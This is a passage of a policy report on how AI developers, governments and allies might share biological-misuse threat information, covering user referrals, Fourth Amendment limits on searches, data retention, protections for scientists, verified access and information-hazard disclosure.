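| Body | Trust | Speed | Expertise | Secrecy | Access for smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
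| New fusion centre | Good if the promised limits hold | Slow to create, then fast | Potentially the best | Strong | Depends on who gets a seat |
| Fusion point in an existing office | Depends on the office | Fast | Would need to borrow biologists | Strong in an intelligence agency | Good |
| CAISI | Mixed since June 2026 | Fastest | Strong on models, weak on attackers | Limited | Fair |
| Frontier Model Forum | High among members | Fast | Strong on models | Weak | Poor for non-members |
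| Separate deals | High once established | Slow for each new firm | As good as the agency involved | Strong | Poor |

A fusion point looks like the best place to start, with CAISI running the unclassified tests. It could begin with a few security-cleared people from each major developer, cover only biology at first, and grow into Hersman's centre if the exchange proves useful. Britain is already trying something similar inside government with MI5's new AI centre. Hersman thinks negotiating a joint centre with allies would take too long and prefers to link national bodies, beginning with the existing relationship between CAISI and AISI.

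To be fair to all developers, the fusion point should also have a rule that whenever it gives one company an unclassified summary or a list of indicators, it offers the same to every developer that can show it will keep the material safe. A small company may not be able to afford a secure room or a cleared employee, but it could still use a two-page summary and a tested set of artificial conversations.

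The timing of threat information matters most for developers of open-weight models. They can't impose a new filter on a model after releasing it, so the information has to reach them while they are still deciding what to train the model on and whether to release it.

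## Protecting users, scientists and dangerous knowledge

User referrals, model reports and threat briefings give more people access to sensitive material, which can harm users and scientists or help an attacker. Each of these dangers has safeguards, but most either make real threats harder to find or depend on officials behaving well.

### Scanning everyone

A developer looking for a handful of dangerous users must scan the conversations of millions of others. Software does nearly all the reading, but people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab predicts that users who think any remark could trigger a police report will change what they say or stop talking.

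Research on Wikipedia use provides some evidence of this chilling effect. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about a fifth after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance, though other events may explain part of the fall. In biology, the people most likely to stop asking are those with lawful reasons, such as a nurse who wonders whether a patient's sores could be anthrax. An attacker who fears detection can switch to an open-weight model.

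*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) suggests protecting users by limiting automated scans to listed signs of catastrophic misuse and forbidding companies to pass on unflagged conversations in bulk. The software would then miss any threat nobody thought to list. The list itself is the weak point, because officials can lengthen it after each frightening incident until it covers ordinary crime. Companies could make such additions harder to hide by publishing the categories, though not the exact indicators.

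An agency may also want to reuse data it collected to stop a biological attack, for example in an immigration case or an investigation of protesters. In an opinion released in 2023, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described how the FBI had broken its own rules by searching a foreign intelligence database for people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

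De Mello Barreto proposes a law against using the data for anything except preventing catastrophic harm, even if it reveals another crime. That would sometimes protect a criminal, and most legislatures would probably want an exception for threats to someone's life. The FBI's record suggests that a ban also needs a log of every search and someone outside the investigating team to read it.

### When a company's search counts as the government's

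The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires the government to get a warrant. It doesn't restrict private companies, so a developer can scan its own service as far as its terms and other laws allow. If evidence from a scan reaches court, judges ask whether the company was acting for the government and whether officials examined material the company had not.

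*United States of America v. Richard Edward Brillhart* (2026), a ruling by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts the leading case on the second point, *Jacobsen* (1984). Staff at a freight company opened a damaged package, found white powder and called a federal drugs agent, who inspected it without a warrant. The Supreme Court allowed the inspection because the agent learned nothing important that the staff had not already discovered. Under this private-search doctrine, officials without a warrant may repeat a private search but not go beyond it.

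The Supreme Court explained in *Skinner* (1989) how a private search can become a government one. Federal rules authorised railway companies to test staff for drugs and alcohol, overrode conflicting state laws, and stopped the companies from bargaining away their authority to test. The court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to tests the rules did not require, because the government had strongly encouraged them.

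The closest precedent for a user referral is *United States v. Carsten Rosenow* (2022), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California. Yahoo had investigated the sale of child abuse material after a tip from a money transfer company, and met the FBI several times to discuss what it found. Facebook searched Rosenow's account because an FBI agent had marked a subpoena "child safety", which automatically triggered a review. The court asked whether the government knew of and acquiesced in the searches, and whether the companies meant to help the police or serve their own ends. It decided that both companies had acted privately, since the FBI had not asked for either search and both had business reasons to remove such material. One of the three judges disagreed about Yahoo because she considered its motives closely tied to law enforcement.

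In that court, a wish to prevent crime does not by itself make a search private. An AI developer could easily show another motive, because a biological attack traced to its model would badly damage its business. The agency's behaviour therefore matters more than the developer's motive. The table gives rough readings of the law, based mostly on cases about child abuse images.

| What the agency does | Likely position under the Fourth Amendment |
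|---|---|
| Gives all developers a list of general warning signs | Usually safe |
| Asks a company to search a named user's conversations | The company probably becomes the government's agent, so the agency needs a warrant |
| Makes every company scan for biological misuse | Open to challenge under *Skinner* |
| Reads flagged messages that no employee has read | Courts disagree |
| Demands the names of everyone who asked about a certain disease | Unsettled, even with a warrant |

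The first row draws on the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Andreas W. Rauch Sharak*, which held that giving Google a list of known illegal images was too remote from the search to count as taking part in it. NNSA did more for Anthropic's nuclear classifier because it also commented on the scores. A defendant might call this a joint effort, which the Wisconsin court treats as one sign of a government search. But Anthropic ran the classifier itself and had its own reasons for wanting it, so the argument would probably fail.

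The second row limits what a fusion centre could do. Its analysts could describe a pattern to a company, but they shouldn't hand over a name and wait for results. An agency also shouldn't exploit the kind of automatic review that Facebook had. The agent in *Rosenow* did not know that the subpoena would trigger a search, and an agent who used the same wording in order to trigger one would be in a much weaker legal position. For a named user, the agency should get a warrant or, if lives are in immediate danger, rely on the emergency disclosure rules.

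A duty to scan is riskier than a duty to report. The Ninth Circuit upheld the federal reporting law partly because it expressly does not require companies to search. The Cooper Davis Act, a proposed American law, would have required companies to report drug crimes and forbidden them to deliberately blind themselves to violations. Park (2025) argues that this would push companies into large-scale automated searches for a crime that depends heavily on context. Biological misuse depends on context at least as much, so a similar law would face the same objection.

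Some privacy advocates say that even the existing reporting law goes too far. In its *Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026), the Project for Privacy & Surveillance Accountability argues that fines of up to $850,000 for a first failure to report effectively force companies to search. Courts have almost always rejected similar arguments, but they might be more receptive if Congress added a penalty for not searching.

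The fourth row reflects a split between federal appeals courts over whether police need a warrant to open a file that Google's software has matched to one an employee already judged illegal. The software matches files by their digital fingerprints, so the two files are the same. The Eleventh Circuit decided in July that police may open the new file without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit (2021) had ruled that officers needed a warrant to open email attachments no Google employee had viewed. The U.S. Supreme Court scheduled a petition on this question for its conference of 28 September, according to the docket for *Michael Joseph Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026).

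An AI company's position is weaker than Google's, because a classifier's flag on a new conversation is only a prediction. To be safe, an employee should read everything the company sends, including the model's replies, before an officer does. This review takes time in an emergency and exposes more staff to private or dangerous material.

### What police can demand

Police can also serve the company with a legal demand. Stanford CIS (2026) argues that the Stored Communications Act already requires them to get a warrant for users' prompts and a model's responses. Constitutional protection is less certain. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found in May that no federal court appeared to have decided whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in chatbot histories. Under the older "third-party doctrine", people lose that expectation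 when they voluntarily give information to a business.

Courts have since narrowed that doctrine. In March the Fourth Circuit held in *United States of America v. Nico Aaron Lowers* that people keep an expectation of privacy in files they store online. ZwillGen's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026) explains that a user who lets a provider scan those files does not also let the government search them. In June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie* that police carry out a search when they obtain even two hours of a phone's location records from Google. A conversation can reveal more than a location, so chatbot users now have a strong case for the same protection.

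*Chatrie* did not settle whether police can use a warrant to search a whole database for an unknown suspect. In September 2025, federal investigators obtained a similar warrant involving ChatGPT. According to the Congressional Research Service, a suspect in a child exploitation case had told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and the warrant ordered OpenAI to identify whoever had typed that prompt.

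That warrant was narrow because so few people would ask that question. A demand for data on everyone who asked how anthrax spreads would cover students, doctors and worried parents. Best Lawyers suggests that the strongest objection to demands for chatbot conversations may come from the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A judge could reasonably require a prompt to be nearly unique before allowing a search for everyone who entered it.

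All these limits protect users less than they seem to. Courts enforce them mainly by excluding evidence from trials, which does little for someone whom agents question but never charge. An agency that only wants to stop an attack may be willing to lose the evidence. Even the defendant in *Chatrie* will probably gain nothing, because the police relied on a warrant in good faith, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search of a foreign citizen's homes in Mexico, so it may do little to protect foreign scientists abroad.

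### Keeping less data and letting people object

Legislators and companies therefore have to provide most of the protection. Data minimisation means collecting and sharing only what a stated purpose requires. European data protection law makes this a general duty and limits how long companies can keep personal data. The United States has no general federal equivalent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants laws that limit what AI companies collect, keep and disclose.

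A company that refers a user for a suspected biological plot should send the whole relevant conversation, because extracts can mislead, but leave out unrelated conversations, such as one about the user's marriage. Investigators may then lack background that would have cleared the user or made the threat clearer, but they can ask for it later with a warrant.

Retention limits involve a similar trade-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers clear 1,000 flagged users a month. If the company keeps their conversations for two years, it will hold those of 24,000 cleared users at any time, compared with 3,000 if it deletes them after three months. But a novice's biological plot could take six months or more, so early deletion could destroy evidence from the plot's first months. The company could delete the text after three months but keep a one-line note for a year, recording when and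 why reviewers cleared the user.

Preservation requests are the weak point in protecting users, because they can "quietly defeat the 'delete' button", as *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* puts it. In *Rosenow*, the FBI asked Yahoo three times in about six months to preserve users' communications. The court found no unreasonable seizure, because agents still needed legal process to read them. Limiting how many times agencies can renew a request without a judge's approval would close most of this gap.

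Independent oversight can catch misuse that individual users never discover. De Mello Barreto suggests creating boards to review monitoring patterns and giving users a right to sue over improper access. But a government can disable a board by removing its members. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counter-terrorism programmes, leaving it without a quorum. Judges are harder to remove, which is an advantage of the British system, where judicial commissioners approve many surveillance warrants and a separate tribunal hears complaints.

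Some Canadians have proposed an independent body of threat-assessment professionals to sort companies' reports before the police see them. Diab doubts this would solve the basic problem, because the body would still receive fragments of text from constant scanning and know little about the person's life. That objection is somewhat weaker for biology, because a specialist can often tell from a conversation whether a plan makes technical sense, though not whether the user means it.

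It is difficult to tell users they have been reported, and let them appeal, while keeping an investigation secret. American law bars banks from telling customers about suspicious activity reports, because a guilty customer could destroy evidence. A chatbot company could wait six months before telling a user about a report, or longer if a judge agreed. Someone planning an attack over several years might still benefit from the warning. Agencies might also request extensions routinely, so the judge should require a specific reason each time.

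Account bans need a faster appeal because the user already knows about them. A different reviewer should decide the appeal and be able to consider a letter from an employer or safety officer. EFF wants companies to require warrants, resist unlawful bulk demands and publish how many government requests they receive. Companies could also publish how many bans they reverse on appeal, which would give outsiders some idea of the error rate without exposing anyone.

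### Scientists under suspicion

Public suspicion can damage a scientist long before any trial. In 2002 the US attorney general named Steven Hatfill, a former Army biodefence researcher, as a "person of interest" in the anthrax letters case. Hatfill lost a university job, though prosecutors never charged him. In 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million, and it later formally cleared him.

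Nationality and foreign links can have the same effect. In 2021 American prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding connections to China. They dropped the case a year later, and the Justice Department soon ended the wider China Initiative, which critics said encouraged racial bias. A developer that treats a Chinese employer as a sign of danger could automatically repeat this mistake on a much larger scale.

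A developer should therefore never refer anyone because of nationality or employer alone. An affiliation can make worrying conduct, such as work on delivery, more concerning, but a reviewer should ask whether the same conversation would have caused concern if it came from a laboratory in Boston. Under this rule, developers would miss some early warnings about state programmes, where the affiliation may be the only visible clue. The rule could also fail because language, location and funding can reveal nationality indirectly, so a classifier could learn the bias without anyone intending it. Developers could check for this by testing the classifier on pairs of conversations that differ only in those details.

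Scientists can also lose access to their tools without being accused of anything, as foreign nationals did under the June 2026 export order on Fable 5. Bans on linked accounts can also stop work that broke no rules. Anthropic found nine accounts associated with a Russian group developing military drones, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. The company had good reason to act against such a small team, but applying the same logic to a university's shared network could cut off an entire department because of one researcher.

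### Verified access

Verified-access programmes let approved scientists use abilities that a developer blocks for everyone else. Anthropic already does this with Mythos, and OpenAI announced a special access programme for vetted life scientists in August 2025. Once legitimate specialists have separate access, developers can keep the public filter strict while hindering research less.

A good programme would check who the applicants are, whether their institution will vouch for them and whether the project needs the restricted help. The last check matters most, because a trusted cancer researcher may not need help with dangerous viruses. Approval could cover one project and expire after a year.

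Large universities will find these checks easy, but new companies, independent researchers and laboratories in poor countries may struggle. An outside body could help by vetting each scientist once for several developers, which would also spare applicants from describing unpublished ideas to companies that have their own biology teams. However, one wrongful refusal could then lock a scientist out of every leading model, so the body would need an appeal panel and a deadline for decisions.

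Verification works poorly against insiders. The Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would have passed almost any check of identity or employer, and he kept access to dangerous organisms for years after the attacks. Approved users can also let others use their accounts, as the resellers in Anthropic's misuse cases did with ordinary accounts. Developers still need to monitor verified users, but their classifiers should treat technical questions from these users as normal and flag requests that depart from the approved project.

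The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* recommends customer verification and mandatory reporting of failed legitimacy checks for DNA orders. Extending the reporting rule to AI access would be a mistake unless it covered only failures such as forged documents. A start-up could fail a check because it has no website, and scientists would be less likely to apply for access if they feared that a rejected application would be reported to the FBI.

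### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Technical details are the clearest example, but a warning that contains none can also be hazardous, because people can learn from it which ideas are worth pursuing. In a 1999 memo, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said such weapons were easy to make.

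Before sharing a finding, its owner should weigh how much it would help attackers against how much it would help defenders. If attackers probably know it already, secrecy mostly harms defenders. If nobody can fix the problem, as with a dangerous ability in an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, there is much less reason to publish the details.

Tiered access is a compromise that gives people only the detail they need, and it works best when set up in advance. In late 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of studies on how bird flu could spread between mammals, and suggested giving the full versions only to people with a good reason to see them. No system existed for this. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both journals published them in full.

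### How Microsoft disclosed a screening weakness

Microsoft handled a similar problem more successfully. In the autumn of 2023 its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, began to suspect that AI had created a weakness in the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz and a colleague, Bruce Wittmann, needed suppliers' help to test this suspicion, so they took it to the chief executives and senior scientists of two leading suppliers.

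After the tests confirmed the weakness, Horvitz and Wittmann delayed publishing it and formed a small, confidential team that included makers of screening software. Jacob Beal, a scientist at one of these firms, pressed the team to decide how dangerous the information was and who could safely know it. The team reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the work within hours was already close enough to the problem to be included. Beal said of such people that "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them".

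That test is sensible for choosing collaborators, but it measures skill rather than intentions, so an extremist with the right training would pass. The team therefore also needed personal trust, which is easier to find among a few established companies than across a worldwide industry.

Microsoft's security staff advised the team to borrow from emergency response in cybersecurity, where researchers privately report a flaw to those who can fix it, then publish once a fix exists. The makers of four screening tools took part in the tests. After they updated their software, each new version missed only a few percent of test cases, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). The team published its findings in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after the project began. It placed the most sensitive data with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative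 for Science, a neutral body. Researchers must apply to that body for access.

The order of events was right, and publication let other scientists examine the work and suppliers outside the team learn that they needed an update. But the delay left those suppliers exposed for two years without knowing it, and the repair has not reached everyone. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) acknowledges that most DNA-order screening is still voluntary and uneven, so an attacker could look for a supplier that screens badly or not at all.

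Tiered access may also protect less as AI improves. AISI has been testing AI's ability to rebuild withheld tools from published papers, and the same ability could help someone reconstruct withheld data. Holders of sensitive material should therefore review each year whether the restrictions still keep any of it from a capable attacker.

### Company secrets, leaks and political misuse

Developers worry that a report to government will reveal trade secrets, such as how they train a model. American law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, but an official who later joins a rival company still remembers them. Agencies can ask about test results and safeguards without asking about training methods, and can impose a waiting period before officials join a rival company. That would make it harder to recruit experts, who are already scarce.

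Competition law limits what rival developers can safely tell each other. They can exchange warning signs and methods of attack with little risk if they avoid discussing prices, release dates and business plans. A shared list of banned users is more troubling, because competitors would jointly refuse to serve the same people, and an innocent scientist on the list could lose access to every major model at once. Sharing the evidence and letting each company decide for itself would be safer, though a dangerous user might keep access to some models for a few more days.

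Public-records laws give journalists and citizens the right to request government documents. American federal law exempts classified material and confidential business information, and legislators can add a specific exemption for threat reports. That exemption should cover the reports themselves but not yearly totals and error rates, so that the public can learn how often referrals are wrong. State records laws could also expose applications for verified access from scientists at public universities.

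Exemptions from disclosure do not protect information from hackers. In January 2024 intruders got into a US government system that held security assessments of chemical plants. The cybersecurity agency found no evidence that they had taken data, but still had to warn the companies. An agency can limit the damage from a similar breach by storing user records, threat intelligence and reports of safeguard flaws in separate systems, although analysts will then find it harder to spot connections between them.

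Political misuse can be harder to prevent than theft, because the people responsible may be in charge of the safeguards. If a safeguard is only a software setting, an official can ask an engineer to change it. Anthropic's misuse report describes how a consultant, probably working for Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The consultant had the warrant check removed from the part of the system that wrote dossiers on phone numbers, and had that part keep data indefinitely.

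Companies that share data also depend on governments for contracts, export permission and favourable rules. De Mello Barreto notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg regretted giving in to official pressure to remove posts during the COVID-19 pandemic. A written record of every informal request, open to a court or a bipartisan legislative committee, would discourage officials from using a biological threat channel to pursue critics. However, officials may make their requests by telephone to avoid the record.

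### Sharing with allies

A plot can involve a user in one country, a developer in another and a DNA supplier in a third, so allies need to share some of this information. The usual safeguard is originator control, under which a government may not pass on an ally's intelligence without that ally's permission. It protects sources, but it can delay a warning to a company, and nobody can enforce it against an ally that ignores it.

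Distrust between governments can also limit information sharing. In the 2025 opinion article *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, Hiebert writes that American allies, reportedly including Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, are increasingly wary of sharing secrets with Washington because they suspect that the White House might pass them to Moscow. The article gives no example of an ally withholding a biological warning, so the effect on this field is unknown. Even a short delay could matter for a warning about an outbreak or stolen model weights.

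Allies can rely less on trust by routinely exchanging less sensitive material, such as test methods, general warning signs and unclassified summaries, and sharing names and sources only in specific cases. Before naming a scientist, an agency should consider whether the receiving country might detain or mistreat that person, and should attach conditions on further use of the information. It should never ask an ally to collect information that the agency itself is legally barred from collecting. To check this, an outside overseer needs to see both the requests sent abroad and the information that comes back.
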